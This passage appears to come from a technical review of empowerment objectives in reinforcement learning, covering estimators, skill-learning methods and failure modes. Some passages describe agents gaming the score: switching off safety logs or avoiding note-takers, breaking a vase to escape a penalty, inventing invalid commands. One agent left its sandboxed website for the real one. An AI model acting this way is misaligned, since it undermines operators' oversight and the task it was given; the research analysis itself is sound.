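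IC2 combines two ways of becoming certain, which later theoretical work separates. Csaky proves that an agent can predict a hidden variable perfectly either by identifying its value or by overwriting it. Someone who wants to know whether a lamp in another room is on can go and look, or cut the power to the whole house. Either way, they know the lamp's present state, but after cutting the power they can no longer find out whether it had been on. Identifying the variable requires enough memory to store its value, while overwriting it requires enough control to set it.

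In one of Csaky's test problems, an agent can either inspect a hidden four-bit value or overwrite it, and a later task depends on the original value. An agent rewarded only for predicting the final value chose to overwrite it and then succeeded at the later task 6.2% of the time, the rate for guessing among 16 possibilities. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the original value inspected it and always succeeded. Csaky built the problem to expose this failure, so the result shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

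## What learned estimates of empowerment count as an outcome

Calculating empowerment over ten steps already took too much computation on the 5-by-5 grid with two food sources. Craftax-Classic, a fast version of a Minecraft-like game called Crafter, gives an agent 17 actions and describes its surroundings with 1,345 numbers. There are about two trillion possible ten-step action sequences, and the agent may never see the same description twice. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm requires the probability of every outcome after every sequence, and an agent that seeks empowerment needs the algorithm's result for each state it might visit.

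Researchers train neural networks to estimate empowerment from experience. They must choose what information about the outcome the network receives, and the estimate covers only control over that information.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

Section 2 calculated mutual information from the uncertainty about the outcome. Because mutual information is symmetric, the calculation can also start from the uncertainty about the action:

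I(A; O) = H(A) − H(A | O)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions from a known starting state, and O is whatever serves as the outcome. The first entropy is easy to compute because the agent determines how often it takes each action. The second is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the outcome is known. It depends on p(a | o), the true probability of each action given each outcome, which is unknown for a large environment. A classifier network estimates this probability by taking the outcome as input and assigning a probability q(a | o) to each action the agent might have taken.

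Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, works through the substitution step by step. The result has three terms:

I(A; O) = H(A) + E[log₂ q(a | o)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

E is an average over the agent's actions and the outcomes that follow. KL is the measure of distance from Section 5, here between the true probabilities and the classifier's guess. It cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

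I(A; O) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a | o)]

If the switch puts the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten and the agent uses both settings equally often, the true mutual information between the setting and the lamp is 0.531 bits. A classifier that assigns 90% probability to the setting that matches the lamp gives a bound of exactly this value. An untrained classifier that always assigns 50% gives a bound of zero. An overconfident one that assigns 99% gives only 0.32 bits, because in one case out of ten it assigns just 1% to the true setting. Training the classifier raises the bound without changing the switch.

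To use the bound as a reward, the agent receives log₂ q(a | o) − log₂ p(a) after each outcome, where p(a) is the probability with which it chose that action. The average reward equals the bound, so the agent learns to produce outcomes from which the classifier can identify its action. The estimate can fall short of true empowerment if the classifier is inaccurate or if the agent isn't using the mix of actions that carries the most information.

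*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) brought this approach to deep learning, using a network that infers a whole action sequence from its result. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced fixed sequences with options, or skills, which can react to what happens along the way. The agent picks a skill, follows it to the end, and gets a reward if a classifier can identify the skill from where the agent started and finished. The average reward is the logarithm of the number of skills the classifier can tell apart. The paper also proposed a version without an explicit list of skills, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that this version's reward is biased and keeps the agent from reaching maximal empowerment.

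A classifier has no basis for recognising a skill in a place the agent has never been. With 50 equally likely skills, the agent receives a reward of log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, in a familiar state where the classifier identifies the skill with certainty, and no reward in a new state where the classifier gives every skill the same probability. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, discuss this as a known obstacle to exploration but think it fits the original idea of empowerment, which counts only influence the agent can perceive.

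### The classifier's inputs

The bound concerns only the classifier's input, whatever else the agent can perceive, so that input determines what counts as an outcome, as the sensor matrix C does in Section 2. In Section 4's example, where separate switches control a valve and a lamp, a classifier that receives only the lamp's state gives the agent no reward for operating the valve.

The designer also chooses which moments of a skill count as its outcome. The classifier of Gregor and colleagues identifies a skill from its start and end states. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a skill-learning method whose classifier has to recognise the skill from each state along the way. An agent can succeed under DIAYN by holding a recognisable pose.

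The starting state matters too. As with the driver who brakes at red lights, a score can include information that has nothing to do with influence. Belikov shows that this happens when the network learns to match a starting state and action with the right later state, and the wrong answers it has to reject come from all over the environment. The score then measures:

I(S, A; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′ | S)

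S is the starting state and S′ is the later one. Only the second term measures influence. A passenger on a train would score high on the first term, because the train's current position is a good predictor of where the passenger will be in a minute, whatever the passenger does.

### Different by how much?

Mutual information depends on whether outcomes can be distinguished, regardless of how far apart they are. A robot that can hold its hand in any of 1,024 positions spaced 0.01 mm apart has ten bits of empowerment if the classifier receives the exact position, while one that can go to either of two rooms has one bit if the classifier receives only the room.

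Božić and colleagues saw the effect when they trained DIAYN on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. None of the 50 skills made it run. The agent held a different static pose for each skill, sometimes lying on its back, and the classifier could tell the poses apart. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent did learn to hop forwards and backwards with the same method. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent cannot keep collecting reward by lying in different poses.

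They attribute part of the failure to DIAYN following one skill for the whole episode. If the agent had to start new skills partway through, skills that began in a pose it could not get out of would all look alike and receive little reward.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that for any number of skills and any region, however small, there is a continuous world in which all those skills lead to distinct outcomes inside that region. Empowerment can therefore grow without bound while the outcomes become almost interchangeable for any reward that changes smoothly from place to place. Adding artificial noise, as in Section 2, keeps the score finite.

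Ji and colleagues have a more positive result for worlds with a finite number of states. Their agent learns a set of skills, is then given a random reward that favours no state in advance, and picks the best skill for it. Higher empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the agent's average reward. But an agent waiting to learn its reward can sometimes do better in a state with less empowerment. Suppose one state leads reliably to either of two end states, which gives the agent one bit of empowerment. Another lets it aim at any of three, but it hits its target only 80% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two at random, which gives it 0.66 bits. If the end states' rewards are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, an agent that learns them before choosing averages 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second.

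### METRA and the reply to it

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, responded by replacing mutual information in the objective with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. They defined the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. This works even when the agent's input is a camera image, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far the agent has moved.

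In practice, a network φ learns to place every state on a map, under the rule that states one step apart in the world may be at most one unit apart on the map. Each skill z is a direction on this map, and the agent's reward for moving from state s to s′ is its progress in that direction:

reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

A robot earns little reward for waving a leg, because it can move between any two leg positions in a few steps, so the map has to place those positions close together. It can keep earning reward by walking farther away until it runs out of space.

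Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from camera images alone. This result still depended on what the observations contained, because the researchers had coloured the floor so that the images would reveal the robot's location.

The map's distances are the same in both directions, so it misrepresents changes that are easier to make than to undo. If breaking a vase takes one step and mending it is impossible, the map can put the whole and broken vase at most one unit apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it matters less in their test worlds, where most changes are easy to reverse.

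METRA's success may not have come from giving up mutual information. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA still closely resembles the methods it was meant to replace. They built a method called CSF that maximises mutual information and performs as well as METRA. Both methods restrict the network to comparing a skill with the difference between two points on a learned map. This restriction may be what rules out the static poses, since a network free to use any feature of the two states can pick up tiny differences between them.

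### Finding states with many skills

Learning a set of skills does not by itself make an agent seek empowerment. Ji and colleagues call empowerment as defined in Section 2 "potential empowerment", and they call the influence that a particular set of behaviours actually exerts "effective empowerment". Skill learning maximises effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting point.

*Scaling Empowered Agents*, from October 2026, uses effective empowerment to estimate potential empowerment. Its method, called SEE, trains a skill policy and a state-seeking policy together:

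1. The state-seeking policy acts for 100 steps and leaves the agent in some state s₀.
2. The program draws a random skill z, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to pick the true skill out of a batch of random ones, given an earlier and a later state.
4. The skill policy gets a reward for making its skill recognisable.
5. The program averages the expected skill reward over eight random skills. This average is the state's estimated empowerment, and the state-seeking policy receives it as a reward.

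With S₊ for a future state at a randomly chosen time, the theory gives:

estimate ≤ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≤ empowerment of s₀

The training departs from the theory in several ways, so the estimates are a guide to empowerment but not a guaranteed lower bound on it. In the robot worlds, for example, the classifier learned from pairs of states taken anywhere along a skill, because it otherwise overfitted to the few starting states available.

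The policies received the full observation in every world, but the classifier usually did not:

| World | Classifier's input | State-seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | Inventory (12 numbers) | Gathers materials, makes a crafting table and tools | Mine, build, make more tools |
| Ant | Full state (42 numbers) | Walks to the centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
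| AntSoccer | Ball's position (2 numbers) | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of three cubes (9 numbers) | Moves a gripper behind the cubes and stays there | Knock the cubes in different directions |

According to the paper, the restrictions stop an agent from scoring highly by changing things that are easy to control but meaningless. In Craftax-Classic, the classifier's input left out health, hunger and thirst because the score would have rewarded control over their exact values. A skill for losing health would have counted as an extra option. If health had ten levels, an agent able to settle at any of them would gain 3.3 bits over one that always stayed healthy. The agent still had a reason to survive, since a dead agent cannot change its inventory.

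In Craftax-Classic the agent unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements per episode without any reward from the game. The best earlier result for a method driven only by intrinsic rewards was about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent made tools, fought zombies and surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which the researchers describe as building a house. An agent trained only to stay alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

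These results are partly due to the choice of inventory as the outcome. Many of the achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, change the inventory directly, so the designers had already steered the agent towards much of what the game counts as progress. The same choice may explain some of the house-building, because placing a plant or a table uses up items, and the classifier can detect that whether or not the result gives any shelter.

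Achievements and estimated empowerment did not always rise together. SEE normally corrects the classifier's scores gradually during training so that they eventually estimate mutual information. Without this correction, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but the classifier's scores no longer estimated a bound on empowerment.

For the robot worlds, the paper compares SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, which learns a simplified model of the world in which the capacity can be calculated with a formula. Neither method reliably took the agent to the centre, the ball or the cubes and kept it there. LatentGCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the agent has less control over it. Both methods measure open-loop empowerment, and the researchers had to write their own versions because no complete code was public. SEE worked better than these versions, but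 the comparison doesn't show which difference between the methods is responsible.

### With and without a restricted outcome

The closest thing to a test of the restriction is a comparison of the two Ant worlds, which have the same arena, four-legged robot and ball. The robot went to the centre, where it had room to move in every direction, when the classifier received all 42 numbers, and to the ball when the classifier received only the ball's position. But the starting positions also differed, and in AntSoccer the robot started most of the way to the ball. The paper has no unrestricted run for Craftax-Classic or BuilderBench, so we don't know what the agent would have done there if the outcome had included health or the gripper's own position.

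In a second comparison, the classifier followed the definition strictly, learning only from the state in which each skill began. This version worked in AntSoccer and BuilderBench, where the classifier's input was small. In Ant, where the classifier received all 42 numbers, it learned to recognise slight disturbances, so the estimated empowerment was high but the robot hardly moved.

Two classifiers with the same input can also reward quite different kinds of control, depending on their form. SEE uses the same restricted form as METRA and CSF. When the network could combine the two states freely, the skills in AntSoccer moved the ball into 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version. In Ant, the freer network gave higher estimates of empowerment but produced worse behaviour.

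### Empowerment estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* defines empowerment over the latent state but has to estimate it from the text the agent reads, which on a website is a simplified description of the page. Its estimator, EELMA, uses a pretrained language model to turn each description into a short list of numbers, which is the outcome in practice. Two descriptions of the same situation should get similar numbers, whereas a method that counts outcomes would treat every new wording as a new state.

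EELMA then trains two scores. The first measures how well a later text fits the current text and the action, and the second measures how well it fits the current text alone. Subtracting the second from the first removes whatever was predictable without the action, which avoids the train passenger's mistake.

The result is effective empowerment, averaged over the situations the agent meets. An agent that always took the same action in a given situation, even an excellent one, would score zero there, like the occupant in Section 1 who always leaves the light switch on. The researchers gave the agents many different goals, which made their actions vary.

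The score also measures each action separately. In Belikov's example, an agent makes two yes-or-no choices and then sees only whether they differed. If it chooses at random and its observations don't show the first choice, the two choices together carry one bit of information about the result, but neither carries any alone.

The researchers checked EELMA on two small games where they could count outcomes directly, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Its scores ranked the states much as the direct counts did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They then had a small language model reword every description. On the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, against 0.30 for direct counting on the reworded text. For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper reports a typical error of 0.13 bits, which is hard to reconcile with its appendix, where the average estimate is only 0.025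 bits and the true average is 0.295. The appendix also states that rewording made the estimates for this game much worse.

For a more realistic test, the researchers ran four models, since surpassed by newer ones, on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. They compared empowerment with a reward for success that shrinks the longer the task takes. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites, but the fourth, an online shop, showed no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though none of the simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited, exceeded 0.16.

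Empowerment followed plain success less closely. These are the paper's figures for three of the models on the copy of Reddit:

| Model | Tasks completed | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.71 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.42 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest score. That model took about 20 steps per success, compared with 14 for GPT-4o, so the score may partly reflect speed.

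Some high scores came from text unrelated to the task. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the copy of Reddit in 41% of its attempts and went to outside sites, including the real Reddit. The many different pages it reached raised its score. On a customer-service test called τ-bench, three sizes of Qwen model ranked in the expected order on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the smaller models scored higher. They invented invalid commands, each of which returned a different error message, and EELMA counted these messages as outcomes under the agent's control.

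The researchers also tested whether the score could reveal when an agent gains access. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure is an estimation error. The gap was still clear for passwords, but for usernames it was too uncertain to count as a difference. Such a monitor would not need a list of dangerous actions in advance, but it could detect new access only if the effects appeared in text the agent later read.

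## Maximisers that control displays, records and irrelevant variables

The small Qwen models in Section 6 got high scores on tasks they nearly always failed, because each invalid command they invented brought back a different error message. They hadn't been trained to raise the score, but an agent that had been would have a reason to type invalid commands on purpose, or to look for something even easier to control.

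A robot can have high observation empowerment by controlling a screen, without touching or seeing anything else in the room. Suppose its camera faces a panel of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, and the robot can set all of them within the horizon. It can produce 2¹⁰⁰ images, so it has 100 bits of observation empowerment, compared with 5.52 bits for the best-placed cells in Section 2's maze.

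How the robot uses the panel depends on how it uses the score. A robot that looks one move ahead would stay near the panel but might never change a pixel. The learned rewards in Section 6 are given for influence that the agent actually exerts, so a robot trained on them would keep changing the picture. Belikov expects that an agent able to edit an image would alter many pixels at random and produce something like visual noise, because empowerment includes no preference for regular or meaningful pictures.

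### Reading back one's own actions

A log of the agent's actions is even easier to control than a screen, because it records every action. Salge and colleagues describe the extreme case in the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" from Section 3, where the sensor reports every past action. With five available actions and five steps, empowerment is 11.61 bits in every state.

In this thought experiment, counting shows how the useful differences disappear. The table compares an endless open grid with a long corridor one cell wide. The sensor reports the agent's final position and its most recent actions.

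| Actions on record | Open grid | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 bits | 3.46 bits | 2.47 bits |
| Last one | 7.68 bits | 5.49 bits | 2.19 bits |
| Last three | 10.67 bits | 9.29 bits | 1.38 bits |
| All five | 11.61 bits | 11.61 bits | 0 bits |

Each recorded action narrows the gap between the two scores. When all five are recorded, an agent in the corridor has no reason to leave it.

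Removing the log from the sensor may not be enough, because the 2005 definition allows the agent's later memory as the outcome, and an agent that remembers its actions keeps its own log of them. A milder version of the problem arises when the outcome includes sensor readings from before the agent has finished acting. Salge and colleagues note that such a score partly reflects the richness of the agent's action history, not only what happens in the world. They conclude that the score can guide an agent only if the agent's sensing and actions are limited, and they leave the choice of limits as an open research question.

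### Records that somebody else keeps

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses how to stop a cleaning robot from causing damage in an office. One idea is to penalise the robot for its empowerment. It would then avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there.

One objection from Amodei and colleagues is that someone in the room might be "scribbling down the agent's actions". The notes would differ for every sequence of actions, so the robot would have maximum empowerment even if it affected little else. This too is a thought experiment. They define empowerment over the future state, so the notes count even if the robot never reads them.

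A penalty on empowerment would work badly in such an office. If somebody records everything the robot does, its empowerment is already at the maximum. Fetching the water cannot raise it, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to leave the bucket behind. If the robot can influence whether anyone records it, the penalty gives it a reason to avoid the note-taker or switch off the log. Both results would be undesirable for operators who log an AI system's actions for safety.

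A robot can also keep the record itself. Belikov describes one that watches a dealer turn up random cards and can write in a notebook. If it writes ten letters, each chosen at random from an alphabet of 26, the final page carries 47 bits of information about its actions. Writing at random gives the highest score, because any pattern would make the page easier to predict.

In a variation, the robot has no notebook and waves left for a red card and right for a black one, while the dealer stacks the cards on the table. Anyone who looks at the stack afterwards can work out how the robot waved. Some learned rewards would count ten bits of influence for ten cards, although the robot never affected a card. This is the same mistake as with the driver at the red light. The reward can avoid it by comparing the probability the classifier assigns to each wave with the probability of that wave given the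 card the robot saw. The card made the wave certain, so identifying the wave earns no reward. This correction doesn't fix the notebook case, because the robot does control what it writes.

### Changing the sensors instead of the situation

Klyubin and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to raise its empowerment. It can go to a part of the world where its actions have less noisy effects on its sensors, or it can change the sensors and actuators themselves. They had evolution in mind, but an artificial agent that can adjust its own camera or rewrite its own software could make such changes within its lifetime.

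In Section 3, Klyubin and colleagues discuss an animal living in complete darkness. If sensing carries a penalty, selection for empowerment removes the animal's eyes. But if the animal can produce a flash that its eyes detect, selection keeps both, whether or not the flash is "useful" in the ordinary sense. If the animal can flash while doing anything else, the flash doubles the number of outcomes it can tell apart, which adds one bit of empowerment. The eyes stay as long as the penalty for them is less than one bit. Klyubin and colleagues argued this case without simulating it.

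Producing a signal in order to detect it can be useful. Salge and colleagues mention that an animal in the dark could make sounds and listen for reflections from nearby objects. An animal that can either call or stay silent, and hears its own call, has one bit of control over what it hears whether or not anything is nearby. This one-step score therefore does not distinguish useful sonar from a useless flash. The context-dependent score in Section 5 could separate them, since an animal that has located an obstacle may have more control over where it goes next, while the flash provides no new information.

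### The sensor-evolution experiment

In the simulation from Section 3, the agent could stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and the signal from the central source weakened with the square of the distance. A sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent, all within a square of 21 by 21 cells. It reported which detector picked up the strongest signal, but not how strong it was.

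The evolutionary search for the best sensor worked as follows:

1. It started with five random sensors.
2. Each produced five variants, with detectors added or removed at random.
3. The program scored every sensor by its 4-step empowerment, minus a small charge for each detector.
4. The five best sensors went on to the next generation.

Klyubin and colleagues ran this at least ten times for each starting position, with 1,000 generations per run. In an extended version from 2008, they moved the starting position away from the source one cell at a time. At 12 cells, the best layout of detectors changed from a cluster, which roughly located the source, to an arc, which showed only its direction. Arcs also appeared at shorter distances, but they scored lower than the clusters there.

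The experiment shows that selection for empowerment can fit sensors to a place without anyone specifying what they should detect. But the source never moved and the agent could not affect it, so the readings depended only on where the agent had gone, and the selected sensors in effect roughly recorded its movements.

A sensor with 20 possible readings that directly recorded the last action and part of the one before it would have scored 4.32 bits everywhere, including the distant corner where the best evolved sensor scored 2.81. The search never found such a sensor because the experimenters allowed only signal detectors.

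Salge and colleagues write that the penalty on the number of detectors was there "to avoid degeneracy". Klyubin and colleagues explain that it selects the sensor with fewer detectors when the options are otherwise practically equal, and they call its exact value arbitrary, though small. The penalty removed superfluous detectors, but it could not distinguish a detector that reports something important from one that reports something trivial.

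They also fixed the sensor and searched for actions instead. The sensor gave a rough direction to the source in 16 possible readings, and the program chose up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells in each direction. Near the source, four actions were enough for 4 bits, the most this sensor allowed. Twenty cells away, the score fell to 2.81 bits, and the search kept only two or three actions. Many different sets of actions tied for the best score. When longer jumps were possible, four actions gave 4 bits at all six positions tested.

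Both searches discard whatever doesn't connect the agent's actions to its readings. Klyubin and colleagues expect the same in nature, where information processing uses energy. They suggest that animals would tend to lose actions whose results they cannot tell apart, and senses that their actions cannot affect, unless these bring some other advantage. For example, many animals benefit from sensing an approaching storm, though none can change the weather. Empowerment would favour such a sense only if knowing about the storm gave the animal more control over something else.

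### A dial that has nothing to do with the task

Csaky proves that an irrelevant variable can keep an agent from learning what its task requires. The agent faces a hidden n-bit value Q, with all 2ⁿ values equally likely, and a dial with 2ᵐ settings that is unrelated to Q. The agent can either inspect Q or set the dial.

The dial gives the agent m bits of empowerment, while inspecting Q gives it nothing to control. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the dial and learns none of the n bits of Q. Csaky shows that such a problem exists for any n and m greater than one, so there is no limit on how much the agent can fail to learn. The lower limit of the two-sided bound in Section 4 is exact here, because the agent has m more bits of control over what it observes than over Q.

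In a numerical example, Csaky used a four-bit Q, an eight-bit dial and a later task that depended on Q. The agent that maximised empowerment succeeded at the task 6.2% of the time, no better than guessing. An agent using Csaky's method inspected Q and always succeeded. Csaky calculated the best policy for each objective exactly, so the empowerment agent failed because of its objective, not because of a poor search.

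Other objectives failed in companion problems. In one, the agent had to take a first step that revealed nothing but gave it access to a sensor. An agent that valued only the information from its next observation assigned no value to that step, and it also succeeded 6.2% of the time. In another, the training reward depended on a coarse version of the hidden value. The agent learned that version but not the two finer bits, and it then succeeded at a more detailed task 25% of the time.

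Even a dial with two settings would attract the agent, because inspecting Q scores zero. The number of settings matters less than the agent having to choose between the dial and inspection. If it could do both, empowerment would neither encourage nor discourage inspecting Q. In Section 5, learning the unknown wiring increased the agent's control over the lamp, but here Q is useful only for a later task that the score leaves out.

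Belikov gives a less formal version, in which an agent becomes stuck on a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to use and responds predictably. He compares this to people who become hooked on computer games. An agent can also become stuck on another agent. If one agent sends random messages and another replies to each in a predictable way, the sender controls the reply completely. With 256 possible messages, this control amounts to eight bits per exchange. The two can take turns and both score highly without communicating anything useful.

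### When the full state is the outcome

An agent can affect its observations only by changing the state of the world (Section 4). Anything that carries information from its actions to its sensors therefore still carries that information when empowerment is measured over the full state instead of over observations.

| Case | Support | What carries the information | Effect of using the full state |
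|---|---|---|---|
| Panel in front of a camera | Example | Pixels | The pixels still count |
| Log of past actions | Thought experiment | Log or memory | The score is still the same everywhere |
| Somebody taking notes | Thought experiment | Notes | The notes count even if the agent never sees them |
| Flash in the dark | Thought experiment | Light | The flash still counts, but the eyes add nothing |
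| Evolved sensors | Simulation | The agent's position | Every sensor gives the same score |
| Irrelevant dial | Proof and exact calculation | Dial setting | The dial still counts |
| Traded messages | Thought experiment | Replies | The replies still count |

Measuring empowerment over the full state removes the incentive to change the sensors, but not the incentive to control trivial things. It strengthens the second incentive for the note-taker, because notes that the agent never sees count towards full-state empowerment but not towards observation empowerment.

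The agent may still choose differently, as at the workstations in Section 4, because the full state also includes effects that the sensors don't detect. A different choice helps only if somebody cares about those effects.

A designer could also leave the agent's own sensors and memory out of the state. That would exclude the bits an agent gains by writing directly to its own observation register or by keeping a private memory of past actions. But the panel, the notebook and the dial are outside the agent, so they would still count.

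### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose a narrower outcome variable. If the outcome is the position of a box, then pixels, notes and dials count only if they help to move the box. Salge and colleagues suggested a location sensor for this purpose, and the Craftax agents in Section 6 depended on a similar restriction. The designer has to know which variables matter and be able to measure them.

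Even then, this remedy fails in Csaky's problem, where the agent needs to know Q but cannot change it. With Q as the outcome, inspecting Q and setting the dial both score zero, so the agent is no longer drawn to the dial but still has no reason to inspect Q.

Another possibility is to subtract a fixed penalty from empowerment for each bit of sensor capacity. A sensor that reports the agent's position in the 100-cell maze needs 6.64 bits of capacity and gives between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment over five steps. A log of five actions needs 11.61 bits of capacity and gives 11.61 bits of empowerment. The log gives one bit of empowerment per bit of capacity, while the position sensor gives at most 0.83. At any penalty low enough to make the position sensor worth having, the log scores higher. A designer could penalise logs more heavily, but would first have to decide that logs are less valuable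 than positions. Klyubin and colleagues likewise treat limits on energy, bandwidth and body structure as constraints to add to the model, not as something that empowerment supplies.

Belikov thinks that changing the agent probably cannot stop it from getting stuck on a toy, and suggests changing its surroundings instead. If every action uses energy and a tired agent's movements become unreliable, its empowerment falls as its energy runs out, which gives it a reason to leave the toy and find food. But Belikov expects such an agent to alternate between feeding and playing with the toy. Competitors could disturb the agent or take its toy, but not if they behave predictably or if each agent settles with a toy of its own. Belikov proposes a predator-and-prey simulation to test these ideas but reports no results.

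For the image editor, Belikov suggests an extra reward for mutual information between different parts of the picture. A blank image scores zero because nothing in it varies, and random noise scores zero because no part predicts another. An agent could still draw the same checkerboard every time, so Belikov adds a further reward for variety between pictures and a penalty for unnecessary changes. He concedes that repeated textures or barcodes might still score well. Someone also has to choose how much weight each reward gets.

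Csaky's relevance gate is the most explicit attempt to separate useful control from useless control. For each variable that the agent can set, it uses two numbers:

- **Δ_Q** is the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the target Q that the agent could bring about by setting the variable.
- **Δ_R** is the largest difference in expected future task reward between any two of the variable's settings.

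The gate is open if Δ_Q + Δ_R exceeds a threshold τ, and closed otherwise. It is open for a lamp that lights up a label the agent needs to read, even if nobody cares about the lamp itself. It is closed for the dial in Csaky's problem, because no setting of the dial reveals anything about Q or changes the reward.

The gate is part of Bridge-Gap Pursuit, a method that rewards an agent for reducing what Csaky calls the bridge potential. This total includes the agent's remaining uncertainty about Q and any control it lacks over the parts of the world its task concerns. It also includes the agent's control over variables with closed gates, so that kind of control now counts against the agent. In the four-bit problem, this makes inspecting Q the best choice.

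That success depended on a small world with a known model and a correctly chosen target. In a larger setting, a program would have to estimate both numbers, and an error could close the gate on something important. The formula also adds bits to units of reward, so the designer has to decide how to weigh one against the other and where to set the threshold. The gate is all or nothing, so a dial with 256 settings escapes the penalty if just one setting affects the reward enough.

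Csaky would apply the same principle to language assistants. If an assistant can raise its approval ratings in ways that have nothing to do with what the user wants, its training should ignore those ratings or penalise it for controlling them. To apply this rule, the designer needs other evidence of what the user wants.

Csaky calls the choice of Q "a normative task-design problem". The gate needs a task, although empowerment was meant to work without one. If the designer specifies neither a target nor a reward, both numbers are zero for every variable, all the gates stay closed, and the method penalises every kind of control.

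## Maximisers that keep options open without regard to stakes

Empowerment can give a low score to something with large consequences, as well as a high score to something unimportant like the dial in Section 7. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. The agent can only press the button or leave it alone, so what follows can carry at most one bit of information about its choice, and the button scores the same as a switch for a cupboard light.

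Better sensors would not raise the agent's empowerment above one bit, because its state empowerment, which counts every dark house as part of the outcome, is also one bit. Amodei and colleagues explain that empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control more than its total impact. If the agent had a console that could black out any combination of houses with one command, its empowerment would be a million bits, but the worst it could do would be the same.

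The error matters whether a designer rewards empowerment or penalises it. Suppose the agent could instead work in an empty warehouse with separate switches for 20 lamps, all of which it can set within the horizon. An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the lamps over the button. An agent penalised for empowerment would choose the button, because it adds only one bit of empowerment.

### Breaking a vase to lower the score

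A penalty can also cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Suppose a robot can affect a room only by knocking over a vase. It has one bit of empowerment while the vase is whole and none once the vase is broken. If the designer subtracts 0.1 points per bit at every step, the robot loses 10 points by leaving the vase alone for 100 steps, and it can avoid nearly all of that loss by breaking the vase at the start. The same applies to the power button if the blackout is permanent, since pressing the button once leaves the agent with no further choice.

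Amodei and colleagues still regard empowerment as evidence that a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence. For example, an agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but would have more if it had the key. Amodei and colleagues suggest looking for variants that better match what a designer wants to limit.

Rewarding empowerment reverses the incentive, because a robot that can break a vase loses an option by breaking it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, agree that a maximiser would tend to avoid irreversible damage. But it would also have a reason to stop people from making irreversible changes, such as eating their lunch.

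### Sushi and a vase

One possible fix is to penalise an agent only for reducing its empowerment below what it would have been by default. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of damage this penalty could miss. A conveyor belt in a restaurant carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the agent does nothing, the customer eats the sushi and a vase elsewhere in the room stays whole. Suppose the agent instead replaces the sushi on the belt with the vase, which falls off the end and breaks. The agent has lost every outcome that involves a whole vase and gained outcomes that involve uneaten sushi. Its empowerment may be unchanged, in which case it receives no penalty for breaking the vase.

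Their alternative, relative reachability, checks which outcomes the agent has lost:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x of the world, s is the current state, and b is the baseline state it is compared with. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever reaching x, and in a discounted version it is also lower for states that take longer to reach. Because negative differences count as zero, a newly reachable state cannot make up for a lost one.

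Suppose the agent can put the vase in any of four places by default, or the sushi in any of four places after the swap. If these are the only eight states, its empowerment is two bits in both cases, but relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5, for the four lost vase states.

Relative reachability also penalises greater damage more, though not in proportion. Suppose the world contains only an agent and 100 vases, which the agent can break but not repair. Breaking one vase makes half of all combinations unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it to almost 1, so the first vase adds about as much as the other 99 together. A penalty on lost empowerment would add one bit for each broken vase, if the horizon were long enough to break them all. Counting lost bits works better for adding up similar losses, but relative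 reachability is better at detecting when one thing has replaced another.

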